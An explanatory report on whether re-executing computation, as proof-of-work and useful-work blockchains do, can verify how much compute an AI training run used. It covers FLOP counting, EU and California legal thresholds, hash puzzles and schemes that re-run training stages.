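# Can re-executing computation, as useful-work blockchains do, verify the compute used in AI training?

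## What does it mean to verify the compute behind a training run?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Its usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The largest models take more than 10^26 FLOP. Governments use training compute as a rough proxy for how capable and how dangerous a model might be, partly because a company can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. The European Union and California both attach legal duties to it, and some proposed international AI agreements would cap it.

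The figure for how much compute a training run used almost always comes from the company that did the training. Verifying it means finding evidence that does not depend on the company's word. The prover is the party that ran the training and makes a claim about it. The verifier checks the claim, and may be a regulator, a treaty partner, a client or a node in a blockchain. The claimed compute is the amount the prover says the run used, measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training.

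A direct way to check a computation is to replay it, which means running it again and comparing the result with the record. Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin already rely on checks that take little computation to confirm that a stranger's machine has done a great deal of it. Some newer blockchains try to get the same assurance from model training, so that the electricity also produces something useful. Whether such a check could establish how much compute went into a large AI model depends first on what the training run leaves behind and on which total people mean when they state its compute.

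### The training loop and its record

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training starts with random weights and uses text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the program runs a batch of tokens through the model to get predictions (the forward pass) and measures how wrong they are. It then works backward through the model to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error (the backward pass), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

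The optimizer is the rule that determines each nudge to the weights. Most optimizers store information from earlier steps, called the optimizer state. Adam, a common optimizer, stores two running averages for each weight, so its state is twice as long as the list of weights. Someone who has the weights at step 400,000 but not the optimizer state cannot continue the run as it would have gone.

The numerical examples use an imaginary reference run that trains a model of 10^12 parameters on 1.67 × 10^13 tokens. The run takes one million steps on 50,000 GPUs over about 58 days, so each step handles 16.7 million tokens and lasts five seconds.

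Training uses random numbers at several points, including to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Computers generate these numbers from a seed, a short starting value, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Anyone who knows the seeds can therefore regenerate the numbers without a list of them.

Companies regularly save the whole state of a run (weights, optimizer state and position in the data) so that they can resume it after a hardware failure. Each saved state is called a checkpoint. At three numbers per weight and four bytes per number, a checkpoint of the reference run takes up 12 terabytes. If the prover saves one every thousand steps, the checkpoints divide the run into a thousand segments of about 83 minutes each. The code, data order, seeds and checkpoints make up the training transcript. A verifier with this transcript can load checkpoint 400, run the next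 thousand steps and compare the result with checkpoint 401.

Nothing described so far stops the prover from rewriting the transcript after learning which segment the verifier will check. A commitment can prevent this. It is a short value that binds the prover to the data without revealing it. SHA-256, for example, is a hash function that turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same hash. If the prover gives the verifier the hash of each checkpoint on the day it saves the checkpoint, the verifier can detect any later change.

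A thousand hashes are easy to store, but a Merkle tree reduces them to one. The prover hashes every checkpoint, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. The verifier keeps only the root. When the verifier asks for checkpoint 400, the prover supplies it along with the ten neighboring hashes on the path up the tree (ten levels are enough for 1,024 checkpoints). The verifier recomputes the root from the checkpoint and these hashes, which total 320 bytes. If the checkpoint has changed, the result won't match the stored root. But a commitment doesn't prove how the data was produced, so a prover can commit to a thousand files of invented numbers.

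The hashes are tiny, but the checkpoints behind them must remain available until the check is over. For the reference run, a thousand checkpoints fill 12 petabytes. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying the integrity of training, measured storage on very small networks. Keeping every checkpoint took up to 3.8 gigabytes for a network of 500,000 parameters, and storage grew linearly with model size. Committing one epoch (one pass through the training data) at a time cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17, and the verifier received only the sampled segments, which took up 16 to 77 megabytes. The reference run's model is two million times larger than that network, so the reduction factor is more useful here than the absolute sizes.

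### Counting by arithmetic and by hardware

There are two common ways to put a number on a run. One starts from the model and the data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP each weight requires per token. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes twice as many, or 4, because it computes gradients (the effect of small changes on the error) for each layer's inputs as well as its weights, as *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) explains. For the reference run, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or 10^26 FLOP, which is 10^20 FLOP for each of its million steps.

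This formula is an approximation for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so using the total parameter count overestimates their compute. The formula also leaves out attention, which compares tokens with one another. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* includes attention in its count, which adds a fraction s/6h to the formula's result, where s is the number of tokens in each sequence and h is the width of the model's layers. For a model with 128 layers of width 25,600, or about 10^12 parameters, attention adds 5% when sequences are 8,192 tokens long and 85% when they are 131,072 tokens long.

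The other method starts from the building:

compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that they achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The reference run uses 50,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilization, so it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, and uses 69 million GPU-hours.

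The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), written to help companies work out their duties under EU law, contain both formulas with worked examples. In one example, training a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. At 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilization of 50%, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

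The 40% utilization in that example is an assumption. An outsider might be able to count chips and days, but utilization is harder to determine because it depends on the software and how well the engineers have tuned it. If the reference run had reached 50% instead, the same GPUs would have done 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP over the same 58 days. The arithmetic method requires no facts about the data center, but it does require the true model size and number of tokens, which the prover may regard as trade secrets. Using both methods is better than using only one, because a large disagreement between their estimates would need an explanation.

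### One run, several totals

A training run's compute can have more than one correct value, even if everyone is honest and every measurement is exact. The clearest case is activation recomputation. The backward pass needs the activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes the usual solution, which is to store only the inputs to each part of the model and run the forward pass a second time just before the backward pass. The trained model is the same, but the chips do 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, a third more.

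A developer could therefore truthfully declare 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.33 × 10^25. The lower total counts only the arithmetic required to train the model on its data, while the higher one includes all the arithmetic the chips performed.

Synthetic data causes a similar split. Suppose an earlier model of the same size generated ten trillion tokens, and the company kept the best one trillion for the reference run's training data. Generating text needs only the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so this preparation took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether that compute counts as part of the run depends on how the run is defined.

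| What goes into the total for the reference run | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 1.00 × 10^26 |
| The same, plus attention over 8,192 tokens | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| 6 × parameters × tokens, plus the synthetic data above | 1.20 × 10^26 |
| 6 × parameters × tokens, plus one full recomputation of activations | 1.34 × 10^26 |
| Everything the GPUs could have done in 58 days at peak speed | 2.50 × 10^26 |

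The training totals of different models can also add up to more FLOP than the chips performed. If a company makes two products from one base model, the base run is part of both products' totals, so adding them counts it twice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security processors that would keep a running count of the work behind each result, and cites double-counting as one reason the count needs fairly detailed tracking of where the FLOP came from.

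### The legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is one "with systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The Commission also treats training compute of 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The reference run uses ten times the compute of the higher threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, providers must notify the Commission of the estimated compute, sometimes before training has finished, and the Commission can revise the threshold as technology changes.

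*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026, but the 10^25 figure appears to be unchanged. The changes described in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, concern matters such as later deadlines for high-risk systems, a category that does not depend on compute.

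The European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the long first phase on general text), fine-tuning (later training for particular behavior) and the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. Discarded data also counts, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. A company that merges existing models or starts from existing weights must also count the compute used to produce those weights.

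The list of exclusions is just as important for a verifier. Providers may leave out:

- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research and failed experiments, from which only the staff learned something
- public synthetic data
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during fine-tuning
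- recomputation of activations

When a company recomputes activations, the EU counts the lower total, which excludes the recomputation. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one, although chips can do far more 8-bit operations per second.

The Commission accepts any method of estimation that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This margin is wide enough that a company reporting 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, could in good faith have used 1.17 × 10^25, above it. The guidelines also do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

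California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a higher threshold of more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). From 2027, a state agency must report every year on whether the thresholds still make sense.

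The reference run is almost exactly at California's threshold of 10^26 operations, where the counting method can determine whether a run is over. The simple formula gives 1.002 × 10^26 for the reference run, and any fine-tuning adds to that. A smaller run, at 0.8 × 10^26 by the formula, would take 1.07 × 10^26 operations on the chips if the company recomputed all activations. Orrick's summary of the California definition does not settle which of these two counts is the legal total.

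By October 2026 New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may go further under recommendations announced in November 2026, which are not yet law. They include independent testing and verification at every stage of training, and a power to cap AI systems' development of their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

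### Treaties and paying customers

A regulator can demand documents and punish lies, but a government that suspects another government has fewer options, so the literature on international agreements assumes a much more capable cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider well-resourced states that want to break an agreement without being detected. One of their three example goals is to verify that no training run in known data centers exceeds an agreed amount of compute. They acknowledge that this limit is a stand-in for "no dangerous AI", which nobody yet knows how to write as a rule that an inspector could check. The size of a run is an imprecise measure of danger, and they expect it to become a worse measure as algorithms improve.

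*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that such checks come before cooperation, because states may be unwilling to hold back their own AI development if they cannot trust that rivals are doing the same. No treaty that limits training compute is in force. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that Finland and Norway were leading an initiative, with 20 other signatories and the EU's backing, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body might one day check compliance with a compute treaty.

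A customer who pays another company to train a model receives a file of weights, and cannot tell from the file how much work went into it. The contractor could stop early, skip part of the data or train in a cheaper way than agreed, and keep the money saved. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the reference run costs about $139 million, so a 10% shortfall is worth almost $14 million. A blockchain that pays strangers for training has the same problem, made harder because it may have no information about them.

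### At least and at most

The customer fears that the contractor used less compute than it says, so the customer needs support for an at-least claim, which is a claim that the run used no less than a stated amount of compute. The treaty inspector fears that the other side used more than it says, and so needs support for an at-most claim, which is a claim that a run, a model or a whole site used no more than a stated amount.

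Domestic regulators are mostly in the inspector's position. A company that admits to exceeding 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP has accepted the duties that follow, so the contested cases will be companies that say they are under the threshold. A regulator could settle the dispute by showing that such a company used at least 10^25 FLOP, but the company has no reason to help.

The two claims also require different evidence. A prover can support an at-least claim by pointing to work it has done. Once the verified pieces add up to the stated amount, the claim holds, whatever else the prover did. An at-most claim also depends on work the prover has not disclosed, such as a second phase of reinforcement learning in another building, a few trillion tokens of private synthetic data, or a fine-tuning run under another project's name. Baker and colleagues divide verification in the same way, into verifying that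 the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the prover says they are and verifying that there are no undeclared uses.

Parties can also have opposite incentives when counting recomputation. A developer under a cap on the FLOP that its chips perform gains by leaving recomputation out of its declaration, while a contractor paid by the FLOP gains by including it and could even recompute more than it needs to.

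Some users need both kinds of claim at once. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under EU rules, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a modification of the reference run's model, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier cannot be expected to know or estimate the original figure, the limit falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times lower. To avoid the duties under the higher limit, the modifier needs an at-most claim about its own compute and an at-least claim about the compute another company used, perhaps years earlier.

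At-least claims can also help establish an at-most claim about a site. If a data center's chips could have delivered 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in two months, and the operator can show that permitted work used nearly all of it, then little remains for anything else. This approach, called compute accounting, compares the verified uses of a site's chips with everything the chips could have done. The gap between the two can be large. At 40% utilization, the reference run's GPUs did 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP less than they could have at peak speed, which is more than the run itself used.

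## How does proof of work show that computation was done?

A proof of work is the solution to a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve and very little to check. Anyone who can supply many such solutions has almost certainly done the computation, so proofs of work can support a claim that at least a certain amount of computation was done, even if the verifier never sees the prover's machines. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1990s to deter junk email by requiring computation for each message, and Bitcoin has depended on it since 2009.

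### From junk mail to Bitcoin

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed requiring senders to do a computation for each email. The sender would compute a "pricing function" of the message, the time and the destination, and attach the answer. In their example, finding the answer takes ten seconds and checking it takes a hundredth of a second. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but sending a million advertisements would take one computer about 116 days.

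Dwork and Naor set three conditions for a pricing function. It must be moderately easy to compute, its result must be easy to check, and computing it for many messages must take about as much work per message as computing it for one. Their simplest candidate uses square roots in modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Modulo 23, a square root of 13 is 6, because 6 × 6 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 13. Checking this takes one multiplication. Finding the root is slower, and when the divisor is a prime number 1,024 bits long, no known method takes fewer than about a thousand multiplications.

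Adam Back had not heard of this work when he proposed Hashcash, which uses a hash function instead of square roots. *Adam Back announces Hashcash on the Cypherpunks list* (The Bitcoin Institute) dates the announcement to 28 March 1997, but *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) gives May. Hal Finney and Thomas Boschloo each suggested a simpler version, the type Bitcoin uses, in which the sender looks for a hash that begins with a run of zeros.

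Jakobsson and Juels (1999) introduced the term "proof of work" in *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols*. They also proposed reusing the puzzle work for another computation, as useful-work schemes now try to do. Researchers had already suggested using puzzles to measure activity as well as to discourage it. In one scheme that Jakobsson and Juels describe, each visitor to a website solves a puzzle, and the site's operator shows an auditor the solutions as evidence of its traffic. Another scheme uses puzzles as benchmarks, so that a computer manufacturer cannot exaggerate how fast its machines are.

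*Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008) used the puzzle to let strangers agree on a list of payments without a bank. Computers called miners gather payments into blocks and compete to solve a puzzle for each block. The other computers, called nodes, follow the chain of blocks with the most work behind it. Anyone who wanted to change an old payment would have to redo the puzzle for its block and every later block, while the honest miners keep adding new ones.

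### Solving a hash puzzle

Suppose a verifier sends a prover some random text. The prover then searches for a solution as follows:

1. It joins the verifier's text, its own name and a trial number, called a nonce, which starts at zero.
2. It applies SHA-256 to the result.
3. If the first 20 bits of the hash are all zero, it sends the nonce to the verifier. Otherwise it adds one to the nonce and tries again.

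To check the answer, the verifier joins the same text and name to the nonce it received, computes one hash and looks at the first 20 bits.

Each nonce gives an unrelated hash, so getting the required 20 zero bits on one try is as likely as tossing 20 coins and getting 20 heads. The chance is 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576, so the search takes about a million tries on average. Each additional zero bit doubles the average number of tries. A puzzle with 30 zero bits takes about a billion tries, but the verifier still needs only one hash to check the solution.

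The actual number of tries varies a lot. One search in ten succeeds within about 110,000 tries, half succeed within 727,000, and one in twenty takes more than 3.1 million. After a million failed tries, a prover still needs another million on average.

Jakobsson and Juels allow for luck in their definition of a puzzle's strength. A proof of work is (w, p)-hard if a prover that does at most w steps of computation during the test has at most about a probability p of passing. With the 20-bit puzzle, a prover that gives up after 100,000 hashes, about a tenth of the average, still has a 9% chance of finding a solution. A single solution is therefore weak evidence of how much work the prover did.

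### Estimating work from many solutions

With many puzzles, the good and bad luck mostly cancel out. If each try succeeds with probability p, the number of tries per solution has a mean of 1/p. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is also almost exactly 1/p. For n independent solutions, the mean total is n/p, but the standard deviation grows only to √n/p. The relative error of the estimate is the ratio of the two:

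(√n/p) ÷ (n/p) = 1/√n

| 20-bit solutions | Estimated tries | Typical error | Hashes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 million | 100% | 1 |
| 100 | 105 million | 10% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10.5 billion | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.05 trillion | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |

Requiring many solutions also makes cheating much harder. If the verifier demands 10,000 solutions, a prover that does only 95% of the expected work will find 9,500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 97. Its chance of reaching 10,000 by luck is less than one in a million.

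The verifier could instead set one harder puzzle. A single 33-bit puzzle takes about 8.6 billion tries on average, not far below the total for 10,000 of the 20-bit puzzles, and can be checked with one hash. But the typical error returns to 100%. Using several smaller puzzles, an idea Back credits to Ari Juels and John Brainard, makes the number of tries more predictable but requires a little more checking.

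Analysts estimate the combined speed of the world's Bitcoin mining machines from the blocks they find, because nobody has a list of all the machines. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) covers 2,016 blocks that miners found over 13.0 days in November 2026. At the difficulty at the time, each block took an average of 5.8 × 10^23 tries, equivalent to about 79 leading zero bits. Multiplying by 2,016 and dividing by the time gives 1.04 × 10^21 tries per second, which matches the site's figure of 1,038 exahashes per second (an exahash is 10^18 hashes). Chance alone could easily make this estimate wrong by about 2.2% (1/√2016), or 23 exahashes per second.

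The same method is almost useless over a short period. On 26 November, during those 13 days, the network went 98 minutes and 19 seconds without a new block, as the news site 品傳媒 reported in *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026). Bitcoin adjusts its difficulty to keep the average at about ten minutes per block, and at that average, chance alone should produce about three gaps this long every year. An observer therefore could not conclude from this gap that most of the miners had switched off their machines.

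### Why a cheap check can stand for expensive work

These estimates depend on four properties of the puzzle. The most important is that the prover has no shortcut. For SHA-256 this is an unproven assumption, supported by years of failed attempts to find a shortcut. If a prover secretly knew how to find solutions with half the usual work, 10,000 solutions would represent half the estimated computation, but they would all still pass the check.

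Some shortcuts only help a prover that solves many puzzles. Dwork and Naor warn against a puzzle that involves choosing numbers from a fixed list to reach a given sum, because some preparation on the list greatly reduces the work of solving every later puzzle that uses it. Jakobsson and Juels therefore define puzzles as independent only if solving them together saves no work. The 1/√n calculation also depends on this condition, because it adds up the work for each solution.

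Other shortcuts are deliberate. Dwork and Naor gave two of their pricing functions a secret key that makes them easy to compute, so that an authority could sell cheap postage to legitimate bulk mailers. Back points out that a key holder with something to gain could abuse the key. For example, a website that advertisers pay per visit could use it to fake visits. Hashcash has no key, so the site would have to do as much work as real visitors to fake their visits.

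"No known shortcut" describes what people know today, which may change. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and gave no reason to think that SHA-256 is affected. Two days earlier, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, had urged cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because analytic tools were advancing so quickly. Dwork and Naor thought a broken pricing function would do little harm, since the authority could replace it. That is reasonable for email, but replacing a puzzle does not correct estimates of work that people have already relied on.

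The puzzle must also be fresh, meaning that the prover could not have started on it early. Jakobsson and Juels noticed that Dwork and Naor's scheme lacks this property. A spammer knows the addresses and can pick a future date, so can prepare answers long in advance. Back describes an attacker who spends a year making tokens that are all valid on the same day. He proposes including a public value that nobody can predict, such as that week's winning lottery numbers. In Bitcoin, every block contains the hash of the block before it, so a miner cannot begin the puzzle until someone has solved the previous one.

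A solution must be tied to one prover, or two provers could submit the same one and both get credit. In the 20-bit example, the prover's name is part of the text, so the nonce almost certainly fails for anyone else. Hashcash tokens contain the recipient's name instead, and the recipient keeps a list of used tokens so that none can be used twice. A Bitcoin block includes a payment to the miner that found it. Changing the payee would change the hash, so a thief would have to start the search again. This determines who gets the credit, but not who owns the machines, because a prover can rent them.

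Finally, checking a solution must take far less work than finding it. Jakobsson and Juels call the prover's work divided by the verifier's work the "advantage" of the puzzle. It is about a thousand for 1,024-bit square roots, about a million for the 20-bit hash puzzle, and more than 10^23 for a Bitcoin block. If the verifier repeats everything the prover did, the advantage is 1. Back considered that kind of checking separately and did not count it when he described Hashcash as publicly auditable.

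### The limits of the claim

From a set of solutions, a verifier can estimate roughly the minimum number of hashes that the prover, or someone working for it, probably computed. The verifier can't establish a maximum, because the prover can withhold solutions. If the prover finds 20,000 solutions and submits 10,000, the verifier's estimate will be about half the true number of hashes, and checking the submitted solutions won't reveal the others.

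The solutions also don't show what else the machines did. A data center could solve puzzles for half of each day and train an AI model for the other half. Its operator could then prove how much puzzle work it did to within 1%, but the verifier would learn nothing about the training.

Proof of work only gives an estimate of the number of hashes computed. Hashing with SHA-256 uses operations on whole numbers and bits, not floating-point numbers, so none of it counts as FLOP. Converting hashes into GPU-hours would require knowing which chips did the work, because specialized mining chips compute SHA-256 much faster than GPUs do.

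### What Bitcoin nodes repeat

It is easy to get the impression that Bitcoin nodes verify a block by redoing the miner's work. They do not repeat the search, which would take each of them more than 10^23 tries. A node takes the block's header, a summary of about 80 bytes that includes the nonce, hashes it once and compares the result with the required difficulty. (Bitcoin's hash consists of two rounds of SHA-256, but this makes little difference to the cost.)

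Nodes do re-execute the transactions. Before accepting a block, a node checks every payment in full, including whether the digital signatures are valid and whether the sender has already spent the money. No puzzle replaces these checks. Checking everything is practical for Bitcoin because each payment takes very little computation to check.

The two checks can give different results. If a miner did the full search for a block containing an invalid payment, the header would pass the hash check, but nodes that examined the payments would still reject the block. Nakamoto also describes a lighter method for users who don't run a full node. They download only the headers and rely on the network to have checked the payments. As long as an attacker had more computing power than the honest miners, it could fool these users with invented transactions.

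## How do useful-work schemes check model training and matrix multiplication?

Useful work is computation that serves as proof of work and also has value of its own. In the simplest scheme, a miner trains a model and then solves a hash puzzle that takes about as much computation. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025) explain in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* that this fails because the verifier checks only the hash, so a miner that skips the training has the same chance of winning for half the computation. Making the puzzle smaller increases the advantage of skipping the training, while making it larger wastes more of the honest miners' electricity.

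The useful task therefore has to be the puzzle. This is hard because useful tasks come from customers and vary in difficulty, whereas a hash puzzle is equally difficult for everyone. A dishonest miner could also pose as a customer and submit a task it has already solved.

### Bread pudding, prime numbers and 3SUM

Jakobsson and Juels named their version of the idea after bread pudding, which uses up stale bread. Their example was MicroMint, an electronic payment scheme in which minting coins requires a lot of hashing. The mint could divide this hashing into small puzzles and have other people's computers solve them as proofs of work. The mint could use the results, but the method only suited tasks that already consisted of hashing.

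Miners of Primecoin, a cryptocurrency launched in 2013, look for chains of prime numbers. In one type of chain, each prime is one more than twice the previous one, as in 2, 5, 11, 23, 47. Finding a long chain of large primes takes many failed attempts, but checking one only requires a quick test of each number. It is unclear who needs these primes, and Komargodski and colleagues count work as useful only if somebody would pay for the result.

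Marshall Ball, Alon Rosen, Manuel Sabin and Prashant Nalini Vasudevan took a more theoretical approach in 2017. They built puzzles from three standard problems in computer science:

- 3SUM: given n numbers, decide whether any three of them add up to zero
- all-pairs shortest paths: given a network of n points, find the shortest distance between every pair
- orthogonal vectors: given n lists of zeros and ones, decide whether there are two lists that never have a one in the same position

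The textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for shortest paths, and for decades nobody found a method with a smaller exponent. Ball and colleagues used this to give their puzzles a guarantee that SHA-256 lacks. Anyone who could solve the puzzles much faster than expected could also solve the underlying problem faster, and so disprove a hypothesis that most experts believed.

Ball and colleagues' scheme let the miner choose which instance of a problem to solve, which was meant to make the work useful. But to prove it had solved one instance, the miner had to solve many, and the number grew with the size of the problem. Someone who only wanted the answer would do better to compute it directly. Komargodski and colleagues report that Ball and colleagues withdrew all their claims of usefulness in the next version of their paper.

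*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted the hypotheses for two of the three problems by solving 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about n^2.9995. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, which computes a few chosen entries in the product of two long, thin matrices without computing the rest. Researchers already knew how to translate both problems into this matrix problem, and had treated the translations as evidence that it was hard. Once it had a faster algorithm, the same translations gave faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

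Ball and colleagues showed that a 3SUM puzzle takes about n² steps if 3SUM itself does. Their reasoning is still valid, but that condition is now known to be false, as is the corresponding one for shortest paths. A weaker hypothesis could replace it, such as that 3SUM takes at least n^1.9992 steps. There is little reason to think this is the real limit, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams also give a randomized algorithm for real numbers with an exponent of 1.998. Their results do not affect orthogonal vectors, so puzzles based on that problem keep the guarantee from Ball and colleagues.

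The practical effect is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, and the algorithm's overhead could easily outweigh that. Even ignoring overhead, the list would need about 10^376 numbers for the new exponent to halve the work. A verifier that had used such puzzles to estimate computation would hardly need to change its estimates, but it would no longer have the mathematical reason to trust them.

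### Testing the model's accuracy

Training a model takes far more computation than testing it. Testing the reference run's model on a billion tokens would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the compute used to train it. Several schemes therefore let miners compete to train the best model and check only how well the models perform.

*SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) describes the two phases of Proof-of-Deep-Learning, a scheme from 2019. In the first, miners train models for the same task, and each submits a hash of its model before a deadline. In the second, the network releases the test data, the miners reveal their models, and the full nodes measure the models' accuracy to find the winner. The hash commits each miner to its model, so a miner cannot retrain on the test data or switch to a competitor's model.

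A miner could still have trained its model long before the contest. PoLe, from 2021, tries to prevent this with an extra layer in front of the model's usual input layer. The current block and the miner's candidate block determine the numbers in this layer, so a model trained earlier would have the wrong numbers there. Cao and colleagues report that, in experiments, the layer slowed training but did not reduce final accuracy. A miner might still be able to adapt old weights to the new layer with less work than training from scratch.

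Passing an accuracy test shows that the miner's model performs well on the test data, but it sets hardly any lower limit on the compute spent. The miner could have started from a public model, trained on a larger model's answers or found a more efficient method. Even an honest miner's compute is hard to infer. Cao and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to estimate the difficulty of reaching a given accuracy, let alone adjust it. Another scheme from 2019 avoids having to estimate it by lowering the required accuracy until some miner reaches it.

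Competitions also hide the losers' work. Cao and colleagues imagine five miners, each with 20 units of computing power, training models for the same task. Only the winner's model is useful, so 80 of the 100 units are wasted. An attacker needs only a little more than 20 units to produce blocks faster than the honest miners, compared with more than 100 in a hash-based system. Estimating total computing power from the blocks, as is done for Bitcoin, would fail here because the losers' 80 units don't affect how quickly blocks appear.

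### Re-running training steps

Other schemes check the training itself. The design by Lihu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *A Proof of Useful Work for Artificial Intelligence on the Blockchain*, has a group of miners train a customer's model together. Each miner keeps its own copy of the model and repeats four steps:

1. It loads its next batch of data and applies the weight changes received from other miners.
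2. It runs the backward pass and adjusts its weights.
3. It broadcasts its own largest weight changes, along with hashes of the batch and of its starting weights.
4. It hashes its new weights and weight changes to produce a nonce, then checks whether its block, with this nonce, meets the difficulty target.

A miner could otherwise ignore the training and try billions of nonces, so the protocol allows only a limited number of tries after each iteration. The miner must also commit to the contents of its block several iterations in advance, because it could otherwise get unlimited new hashes by changing a timestamp.

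When a block meets the target, its hash selects ten verifiers at random. They receive the batch, the starting weights and the other miners' changes, and re-run that one iteration. If they get the same weights, they also get the same nonce. DLchain, another proposal from 2020, also relies on re-execution.

In the Lihu scheme, a passed check shows that somebody computed the winning iteration. Verifiers don't re-run the other iterations, but a long series of accepted blocks suggests that the miner did many of those honestly too. A miner that makes up its weights can still get a winning hash, but its block will fail when the verifiers re-run the iteration, and the miner cannot tell in advance which iterations will win.

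Converting those blocks into FLOP is harder. The number of tries a miner is allowed per iteration is a weighted sum of the batch size and the model size, while training compute depends on their product. Doubling both quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the number of tries. An observer would therefore have to know which task each block came from to estimate the compute.

Lihu and colleagues built a prototype and published an example in which three miners trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. The training ran on a cloud machine with a single GPU, so it could not show whether different types of GPU would produce the same nonce.

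### Adding fresh randomness

In the Lihu scheme, the block does not affect the training. SEDULity, the framework by Cao and colleagues, connects them by using the block to decide the order of the training data. It divides training into stages, each consisting of one or more complete passes through the data. Before a stage, the miner prepares a candidate block containing the hash of the previous block, the miner's identity, a list of payments and the hash of its current weights. The hash of this candidate block provides the seed for shuffling the data. After the stage, the block is valid if

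hash(hash(new weights), hash(previous block)) < threshold

Like a Bitcoin puzzle, this one is fresh and tied to one miner. The miner can't get the seed without the previous block, and a thief who put their own name on the block would change the seed and have to repeat the stage.

Checking a valid block takes a lot of computation. The other miners first check the inequality, which takes almost no work and rejects most fakes. Each of them then downloads the starting weights and the data and re-runs the stage. Suppose there are 1,000 equally powerful miners and one stage in 10,000 wins. For every 10,000 stages of training, 999 miners each repeat one, which adds about 10% to the network's total work. If one stage in 1,000 won, checking would take about as much computation as the training.

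Cao and colleagues also include a check at the end of a task, in which a small group of verifiers re-runs randomly chosen stages. A miner caught cheating loses a deposit.

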